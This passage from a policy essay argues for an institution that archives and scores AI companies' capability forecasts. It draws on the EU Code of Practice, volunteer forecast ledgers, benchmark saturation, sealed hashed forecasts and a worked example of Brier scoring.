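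A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to give officials a late date. If it tells a regulator that its next model may help people make weapons, it can expect questions about its safeguards. The company might still give investors an early date. The toll-road forecaster AECOM prepared a more cautious forecast for banks than the one shareholders saw. If an auditor found a similar gap between an AI company's forecasts, that would be better evidence of strategic misrepresentation than a missed date would.

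Leaders also have an interest in how people remember their earlier forecasts. Amodei supported the March 2025 forecasts by recalling predictions from 2019 that AI would earn billions of dollars and help write code within five years, but didn't point to a record of them. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". Two years is at least four times as long as the period in the March 2025 forecast about code.

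Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, while most other forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. The public record therefore doesn't support dismissing leaders' dates as sales talk. But Todd's assessment is a judgement about a selection of forecasts, and it can't be used to tell honest optimism from salesmanship.

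### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the code.

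Signatories divide most of these risks into tiers according to what a model can do. For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on estimates made with other companies. It must explain its reasoning, assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must use its "best efforts" to gather information relevant to the estimate.

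Suppose a company gives a 30% chance of exceeding its current tier for cyberattacks by the end of 2027, and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. If it exceeds the tier in mid-2028, each forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09. A company that writes only "between 2027 and 2030" would also be right, but an auditor couldn't calculate a Brier score because the range has no probability.

The company puts the estimates in its safety framework and must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record when and why it made each change. If companies comply, the AI Office will build up a dated series of forecasts, a record that most American highway agencies never kept.

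The code calls for a second kind of forecast in the report that accompanies each new model. The company describes its development plans for the next six months and how its future models may differ in ability. It must normally update the report on its most capable model every six months, so each report's forecast could be checked against the next report.

None of the code's ten commitments requires the company or the AI Office to make that check. The yearly review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The code comes closest to requiring an audit in its rule that safety margins must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can't know that accuracy unless someone has compared old assessments with results, but the code doesn't specify who should do this or how.

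Other provisions make scoring harder. Companies must estimate the probability of harm from each risk, but they can do so in words such as "unlikely". The code also notes that what companies tell the AI Office about future developments is "subject to change". This caveat is fair to companies whose plans change, but any company could use it to excuse an estimate that proves wrong.

The public may see none of these estimates. Companies publish a summary of the framework only where it is needed to assess or reduce risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could privately compare the estimates with events, but outsiders could not repeat the comparison. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to inspect models and fine companies.

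### What companies have published

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". Its example tier for cyberattacks has a measurable threshold, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as its public summary under the EU code. The second risk tier for cyberattacks requires "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Judging whether a model has reached that tier is more subjective than applying METR's example. The sections on risk analysis and risk tiers give no dates for reaching the next tier, and the table of contents lists nothing on timelines. OpenAI may have given dates to the AI Office in the full version.

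Ten weeks after the summary came out, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" abilities in cyberattacks, the highest level in the company's older safety framework. It moved the model to more secure research environments. Because OpenAI's estimate of when it would reach that level is confidential, the public can't tell whether it was accurate. OpenAI deserves credit if it was, but if the estimate had put that level years away, the AI Office should know that the company's other estimates may also be too late.

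Forecasts of when a model will reach a safety tier are harder to score because companies sometimes apply a tier as a precaution. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that it has. Amodei said in March 2025 that Anthropic's models might reach its third safety level that year. Anthropic applied the level to a model in 2025, but as a precaution. The forecast was right if "reach" means that the company applied the stricter safeguards, but unproven if it means that the model had the dangerous ability. An auditor could record both the date when the company could no longer rule out a tier and the date when tests confirmed it. The auditor would also need to save the original definitions, since companies can change their tiers, as OpenAI did when it dropped those for persuasion.

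California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. Anthropic says its framework covers risk tiers, safeguards and responses to incidents, and its description doesn't mention forecasts. OpenAI has argued that the law should make companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. This tracking would give auditors outcomes to compare with forecasts, but they would still need the forecasts.

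### Public ledgers

Volunteers have begun collecting companies' public forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts in September. Five had been settled, and one of those had come true. The forecasts it counts as misses include Amodei's forecast of 90%, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. It publishes a grading rule, archived sources and a history of changes to the verdict for each forecast, which is more than many official audits offer.

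The ledger's rules don't always match the forecasts. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would "do better than radiologists". The ledger tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marks the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than people. Two AI models checked the verdict and agreed with it, but this confirmed only that the evidence fitted the rule, which tested a different claim from Hinton's forecast.

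The AI Prophecy Index is larger but less strict. It tracks 56 predictions by three commentators, none of whom runs a major AI company, and labels its verdicts "AI-assisted". It marks Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by mid-2026 as confirmed, though Harris first called that forecast the essay's clearest miss. The verdict is based on the total cloud-computing revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The index also scores statements that aren't forecasts, such as one that no major AI company had promised a fixed share of its resources to safety work at the critical time.

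Neither ledger gives a fair picture of how well company leaders forecast. The AI Forecast Ledger's success rate of 20% is based on only five settled forecasts, and its hit-or-miss scoring counts a forecast that came true a few months late the same as one that was decades out. The rate therefore may not contradict Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as it seems to. The only hit came from a bet between two AI safety researchers. A bet shows that one side thought the event more likely than the other did, and both may have thought it improbable.

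The ledger is also meant to log the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than the rest. An archive of every dated statement would include quieter forecasts and later revisions. For example, the ledger has an earlier forecast by Hassabis of AGI in five to ten years. That forecast needs to stay beside his newer one of two to three years, or he could later claim whichever came true. A full archive would also include bold forecasts that succeeded. Neither ledger lists the forecast that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made in July 2025 about AI's results in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the results.

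## What AI forecasting lacks and how a scoring body could supply it

Nobody has the job of collecting and checking AI companies' forecasts, so volunteers have begun to do it. Some other AI forecasts are collected and checked more thoroughly. The table compares the five transport cases and the four AI cases on the five parts of a scoring institution.

| Case | Archive | Outcomes defined in advance | Independent scorer | Publication | Consequence |
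|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transit grants | Yes, by law | Partly; yardstick changed in 2020 | No, but GAO reviews it | Yes, at long intervals | New forecasting software |
| 210 projects and British uplifts | Incomplete | No | Partly | Results, but not all the data | Standard cost uplifts |
| Toll roads | Mostly winning bids | Partly | Sometimes | Patchy | Lawsuits |
| English road evaluations | Yes | Yes | No, but a separate division | Yes, sometimes years late | Better models |
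| American road archive | Patchy | Partly | Yes | Yes, with data | Voluntary advice |
| Early AI predictions and surveys | Good only for surveys | Seldom | Partly | Yes | None |
| AI tournaments and panels | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, quickly | None |
| AI scenarios | Yes, as published text | Seldom | Seldom | Yes | Authors revise their dates |
| AI company timelines | Confidential or patchy | Seldom | Volunteers only | Patchy | None |

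No case has all five parts. England's road evaluations come close, but ministers could delay the reports. The AI tournaments and panels mainly lack a consequence, because no official has to act differently after seeing a score. The company timelines lack nearly all five parts, although companies and regulators plan safeguards around them.

In some respects AI forecasting is well ahead of transport. People in AI tournaments give probabilities and ranges, so an auditor can check their calibration, while most traffic forecasts are still single numbers. Results also come sooner, since the AI Digest could score its forecasts after about a year, whereas 13 years passed between the last two large American transit audits. The organisers also publish their questions in full, so readers can catch mistakes, as they did with the expert panel's first report.

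Some scoring is now almost automatic. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, takes in new questions and results every night. It generates many of the questions from public databases, such as those of economic statistics and armed conflicts. A scoring body could settle routine questions automatically and leave its staff more time for disputed ones.

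### Keeping the forecasts

The few American highway departments that keep their forecasts have built up a valuable record. According to the National Academies, the American road database includes thousands of projects that had not opened when the researchers did their analysis, so nobody could have picked those forecasts based on their results.

Public AI forecasts are easy to find, but people who collect them tend to notice the boldest. Companies keep most of the forecasts behind their decisions confidential. A scoring body could ask for a record whenever a forecast informs an important decision, such as a safety plan or a law. The three levels of archiving proposed for roads would also suit AI. A basic record would contain the forecast's exact wording, its probability, the date and the decision. The fullest would add the forecasting model's code and data. Saved code would make it easier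 to reproduce the influential models of AI progress and to find coding errors in them. Sarma and colleagues note that independent researchers have not systematically tried to do either.

Governments could collect the records through a national database proposed for another purpose. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that developers report each advanced model to such a database, with safety information, before releasing it. Developers could file their forecasts for the next model at the same time.

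Companies will object that their forecasts reveal their plans. The body can meet much of this objection by accepting sealed forecasts. The company puts its forecast in a file and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The body publishes the hash and the date. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. The file should also contain some random text, or a rival could work out the forecast early by trying every probability from 1% to 99% until one produced the same hash.

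*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a system that records AI systems' forecasts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls, so users don't have to trust a central record-keeper. A company could still seal two forecasts for the same event, one of 10% and another of 90%, then open only the one that proved more accurate. To prevent this, the scoring body would have to number every sealed forecast and make the company open all of them.

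The research group Forethought has proposed tracking the statements of public figures, which would not require their cooperation. Longterm Wiki's *AI System Reliability Tracking* reports that assessing one person would cost "between cents and hundreds of dollars", depending on how much the person has said and how carefully someone checks it. Deleted statements would count against the person, and vague claims would score lower. Tracking everything would stop people from advertising only their successes. But if vagueness lowers the score, readers can't tell whether someone with a low score forecasts badly or speaks vaguely. A clearer method would score the precise statements and report separately how many were too vague.

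### Agreeing on what counts

Transport auditors disagreed about which year and which forecast to score. With AI, people may also disagree about what they are counting. The expert panel's written rules address this problem best, but most scenarios and company statements have no such rules.

A scoring body could refuse to register a forecast unless it specifies the test, the version, the date and the person who will settle disputes. The body should also register a baseline at the same time. The State of AI Report now puts its predictions for the coming year to a live crowd forecast, which can supply the probabilities missing from the report.

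The main objection to precise rules is that they can produce a verdict that conflicts with what the question was meant to test, as the two-year waiting period could on the Millennium Prize question. Loose rules would be worse, because a judge could choose the verdict after seeing whom it favoured. When the registered rule conflicts with the question's intended meaning, the body can publish a score for each and treat the one under the registered rule as official.

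The body could catch some of these problems before registration by testing the wording. It could describe five imaginary outcomes to two people who disagree about AI and ask each how they would settle the question under each one. If their answers differed, the wording would need more work.

### Choosing the scorer

When the American transit agency and England's road company scored their own projects, the counts were mostly trustworthy. The problems came from who controlled the other choices, such as which forecast to score and when to publish.

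Most organisers of AI tournaments score other people's forecasts, which is an advantage. But the field is small, and a few groups write the questions, run the tests and analyse the answers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the available evidence. It found that testing methods changed, new versions of a test did not always keep the same scale, and repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. If an auditor scores ten forecasts against one group's faulty measurements, all ten scores may be wrong.

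Testers can also have financial ties to the companies they test. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed to the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model.

A scoring body should therefore disclose who funds it and take no money from the companies whose forecasts it scores. Company researchers can still help write the rule for judging a forecast, before anyone knows the result. Most of the expertise is needed at that stage, so companies would have less reason to object that outsiders don't know enough to judge AI research. If applying the rule still takes judgement, the body can appoint specialists who have registered no forecast on the question. It can also have a second team judge a sample of the forecasts again without seeing the first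 verdicts.

### Publishing on time

England's road evaluations had no publication deadline. Organisers of AI forecasting exercises have published much faster, but they do so voluntarily, and the estimates that companies send to the EU's AI Office may never become public.

A scoring body could set the publication date when it registers a forecast, as statistics offices announce release dates for economic figures. Anyone who wanted a delay would then have to explain it in public.

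The best argument for keeping scores secret is security, because a score for a forecast about cyberattacks can reveal roughly what an unreleased model can do. The body could publish such scores in groups, after a fixed delay, and say how many it was withholding. Readers would not learn what any one model could do, but they could see whether the dates companies predicted tended to be too late.

### Giving scores a consequence

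Transport audits changed British cost estimates and American forecasting software. But forecasters may adapt to how others judge them, as the American transit agency noticed when it planned to score contractors.

Scores for AI forecasts could already have a use under the EU code, which requires companies to take the accuracy of past assessments into account when they set safety margins. If a company's models had reached new risk tiers an average of six months earlier than it estimated, the regulator could ask the company to have its next safeguards ready six months sooner.

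Forecasters who fear a bad score may become vague, as Australian toll-road consultants did with their disclaimers. Regulators should therefore fine companies for failing to register forecasts, but not for honest forecasts that turn out wrong. For the scores themselves, *Foresight Arena* favours rules that reward forecasters for stating their true beliefs, rather than trading profits, which also depend on timing, the size of bets and tolerance for risk.

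Ranking forecasters takes more questions than most AI forecasting exercises have. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.05 better than another's, and the gap between their scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. By a standard calculation, about 70 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true difference were 0.02, it would take about 440. The 2022 tournament had settled 38 questions, some of them closely related. For the next few years, a scoring body could say more about groups of forecasters than about which individual is best.

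### No single correction

The transport record gives little support for correcting every AI forecast by the same percentage. Errors differed greatly between railways, toll roads and free roads, and on free roads the average error changed direction around 2003. In the American road archive, the average error also ranged from 13.7% at the most accurate agencies to 32% at the least accurate, although the agencies forecast different kinds of projects.

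AI forecasts also miss in both directions. People have underestimated test scores and company revenue, while the *AI 2027* scenario and company leaders have predicted faster progress than has occurred. A correction based on the revenue forecasts would nearly double the next forecast. One based on actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would make each predicted development take about 50% longer. An official who applied both corrections would expect AI to achieve more but take longer to do it.

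Even within one survey, applying the same correction to every forecast does little to improve accuracy. On the AI Digest's five tests, scores averaged 10% above the median forecasts. Raising all five forecasts by 10% would have reduced the average size of the error only from 13% to 12%. It would have improved the forecasts for hacking and everyday computer tasks but worsened the other three. The software forecast would have risen to 97%, when the actual score was 81%. This test also favors the correction, because the 10% was calculated from the same results used to judge it.

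Separate ranges for each kind of forecast, such as test scores one year ahead or revenue one year ahead, would be easier to defend. The scoring body could widen or narrow them as results came in. For now the ranges would have to be wide, because each kind of forecast would have only a few results, mostly about the same companies in the same years.

### Tests that wear out

Unlike a traffic count, a test score cannot rise above 100%. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. After that, a forecast that the best score would exceed 85% was bound to come true however fast AI progressed. Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often reach this point within two years.

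A model may also score high because it has already seen the answers. In one experiment on the MMLU benchmark, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it might have seen the questions in training.

Sarma and colleagues recommend secret question sets with tightly controlled access and tests that add new questions every month. These help, but each change to the questions makes old and new scores harder to compare. Statistics offices have a similar problem when they change the goods in a price index. They can measure prices for both the old and new lists of goods for a while and use the overlap to join the two series.

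Testers could do the same by running both versions of a test on the same models. If models that score 60% on the old version usually score 40% on the new one, an auditor can still score a forecast of 60% on the old version by using results from the new one. The method fails once every model scores 98% on the old version, because those models may differ greatly on the new one. Testers therefore need to start running both versions before scores on the old one get that high.

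### Disputed definitions and private evidence

AI's abilities develop unevenly, which makes AGI hard to define and progress towards it hard to measure. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on which fields remain. People may also use "the arrival of AGI" to mean the first such system, its widespread use or its effect on society. Forecasting each of these separately would remove some false disagreements.

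Forecasts of intermediate indicators are easier to settle. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers reconsider their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. An auditor could test the software indicator with a fixed set of projects. The research indicator is ambiguous in the same way as the forecast that AI would write 90% of code, because half of AI research could mean half the hours, half the tasks or half the results. The scoring body would have to choose one of these meanings before the forecast is registered.

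AI companies hold the best evidence on AI research in their productivity figures and records of code changes. Private toll-road operators also kept traffic counts secret, but outsiders could count cars from the roadside, and they have no similar way to check an unreleased model. Companies may also test a version that customers never get. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released.

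Asking companies' staff how much AI helps them isn't a reliable substitute for the data. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help. Sarma and colleagues propose sharing companies' data with regulators or independent evaluators, possibly through a trusted consortium. Its members could confirm whether a registered indicator had passed its threshold, without publishing the underlying records.

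### Forecasts that change the result

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became an industry target because companies feared falling behind if they didn't match it. A forecast that AI will reach a milestone early could attract money that makes it come true, and a frightening forecast could lead to restrictions that make it wrong.

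Transport has a milder version of this problem. The South Bay Expressway, a toll road in San Diego, opened just before the recession began, and its traffic fell below forecast. The operator raised tolls, which reduced traffic further. An auditor who only compared the forecast with the traffic count would blame the forecaster for the effect of the higher tolls.

Conditional forecasts can solve part of this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous ability a 40% chance of appearing by 2028 if governments do not restrict training, and a 10% chance if they do. If governments do restrict it, the auditor scores the 10% and voids the 40%. A warning that led to restrictions would then not count as a mistake. Such forecasts would also be more useful to officials, who want to know how their choices would affect the risk.

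However, the two probabilities may not measure the effect of the restrictions. Governments are more likely to impose restrictions when the danger already seems close, so a forecaster who believes restrictions help could still honestly give a higher chance of danger with them than without them. The forecaster should state the expected effect separately. Auditors can seldom check that effect, because they can observe only one of the two futures.

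### Catastrophes

Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to score, because an auditor could only record that extinction had not happened. Breaking the forecast into steps partly remedies this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system will gain a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that safeguards will then fail, and a 2% chance that this failure will cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of all three happening.

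An auditor can score the forecast about the ability, and testers can measure how often safeguards fail in trials. If the safeguards fail 30% of the time instead of 10%, the estimate rises to 0.3%. But the trials may not resemble a real emergency, and nobody can test the 2% figure, so two analysts who agree on every measurable step could still differ on it by a factor of 100.

Smaller incidents provide some evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and a scoring body could record forecasts of how often they will occur. People who disagree about catastrophe may also disagree about what the incidents mean. The body would have a better record of the steps before a catastrophe, but officials would still have to judge the arguments about the final step.

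### American commitments and bills

The American plans of late 2026 focus on companies' safety controls. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on dates, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, including an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for controls by 31 January 2027.

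None of the five commitments mentions forecasts. The closest is a promise to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. The dates in that timeline will be targets for the companies' own work, but the new auditors could record them and later report which the companies met. The agreement doesn't require this, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. It describes new regulators, tests and powers to block dangerous models, but no duty to record or score forecasts. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to such a duty, because it would let a federal AI centre require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. A company would have to forecast that growth to choose a sensible limit, so the law could also require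 it to register the forecast.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency among the bill's requirements. One of the bill's sponsors said they were still seeking comments on the text, so there may still be time to add forecast scoring. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

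### Possible hosts

Sarma and colleagues come close to proposing a scoring institution. They want independent researchers to test the assumptions of influential forecasting models and systematically compare the models' predictions with outcomes. They would divide this work among universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so it could continue if one of them lost its funding or independence.

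*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) focuses on measuring outcomes. It proposes publicly funded institutes, modelled on national standards laboratories, that would create and maintain tests of AI. The institutes would have legal protection from the companies they evaluate and would pay leading professionals to help judge AI's work. They could supply reliable results, but someone else would still have to collect the forecasts and compare them with those results.

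A regulator is the obvious host for a scoring body, because it can demand records and inspect models. The EU's AI Office should already be receiving companies' estimates. But a regulator would have its own reputation to protect when scoring estimates it had accepted. If a company had underestimated a danger, a bad score would embarrass both the company and the regulator.

An audit office has less to lose. It would be good at checking whether a scoring body followed its own rules, much as GAO checks the American transit audits. But GAO's two-year cycle would be too slow for AI, and auditors would need new staff to run technical tests. A statistics office would be well suited to running the register itself, because it already works with fixed release dates, stable definitions and careful handling of confidential data. It would have to bring in outside expertise on AI.

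A university consortium could start soonest and attract specialists. But like the University of Kentucky's team, it could not demand records, so it would see only the forecasts that companies chose to share. Its funding might also end before the forecasts could be scored.

Making registration a condition of funding worked for American transit because sponsors needed federal grants. The largest AI companies rely mostly on private money, so governments would have less influence through grants. They could instead require registration from companies that sell AI to public agencies and from researchers who receive public money to forecast AI. Companies could avoid the rule by giving up the contracts, but registering would take little work, and few would want to lose a large customer to avoid it.

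The best arrangement would probably divide the work among several institutions. A regulator would require the forecasts, a statistics office would keep the register and publish the scores, and university teams would decide the outcomes of the forecast questions. An audit office would check the whole system. This is more complicated than using a single agency, but no single institution could choose the forecast, decide its outcome and control the release date.

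Some AI leaders expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, a new institution might arrive too late. A university could start a voluntary register of public forecasts while legislators debated the rest of the institution. It would also have to publish the register more than once a year, because Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes that quickly.

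### A specimen record

This hypothetical record shows how the parts would work together. A company wants to know when its models will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, so that it can move them to a more secure site in time.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Registered | 15 January 2027, sealed, with the hash published that day |
| Decision | Move the models when the chance of passing the threshold within six months reaches 50% |
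| Question | Will any model the company has trained, released or not, solve at least 20 of 40 secret hacking challenges? |
| Difficulty | Each challenge takes a typical expert about eight hours |
| Tests | An outside laboratory tests the company's best model on 30 June 2027, 31 December 2027 and 30 June 2028 |
| Company's forecast | 5%, 30% and 60% by those dates |
| Baseline | 13%, 65% and 97% by those dates |
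| If the challenges change | The laboratory keeps and uses the original 40 |
| Disputes | Three specialists with no forecast on the question |
| Publication | 31 July 2028, whatever the result |

In January 2027 the company's best model solves half of the challenges that take an expert two hours. The challenge length at which the best model solves half has been doubling every five months, and the baseline assumes that this trend continues. Two more doublings would bring the length to eight hours in mid-November. The errors in earlier projections of this kind had a standard deviation of four months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of passing the eight-hour threshold is 13% by the end of June 2027, 65% by the end of December and 97% by the end of the following June.

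The company's best model solves 11 challenges in the first test, 19 in the second and 31 in the third. The statistics office opens the sealed file, confirms the hash and calculates the scores:

| Deadline | Threshold passed? | Company's squared gap | Baseline's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | No | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| December 2027 | No | 0.090 | 0.423 |
| June 2028 | Yes | 0.160 | 0.001 |
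| Average (Brier score) | | 0.084 | 0.147 |

The company did better than the trend baseline, with a skill of 0.43. Scoring all three dates is fairer than scoring only the date when the event happened, as with the Olympiad forecasts. But the three results concern one event, and the company won narrowly. If its model had solved one more challenge in December, the company would have scored worse than the baseline (0.22 against 0.05). The office therefore publishes the number of challenges solved alongside the scores, and it adds the result to the company's other records rather than ranking the company on this result alone.

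The company also registered a revised forecast in January 2028, giving a 70% chance of passing the threshold by June. That was above the company's 50% limit, so it started moving its models and finished in March. The office scores the revised forecast separately because it informed a different decision. Nobody can tell whether the move came in time, since the model passed the threshold between the December and June tests. The regulator then requires monthly tests whenever a company forecasts a more than 25% chance of passing a threshold within six months.
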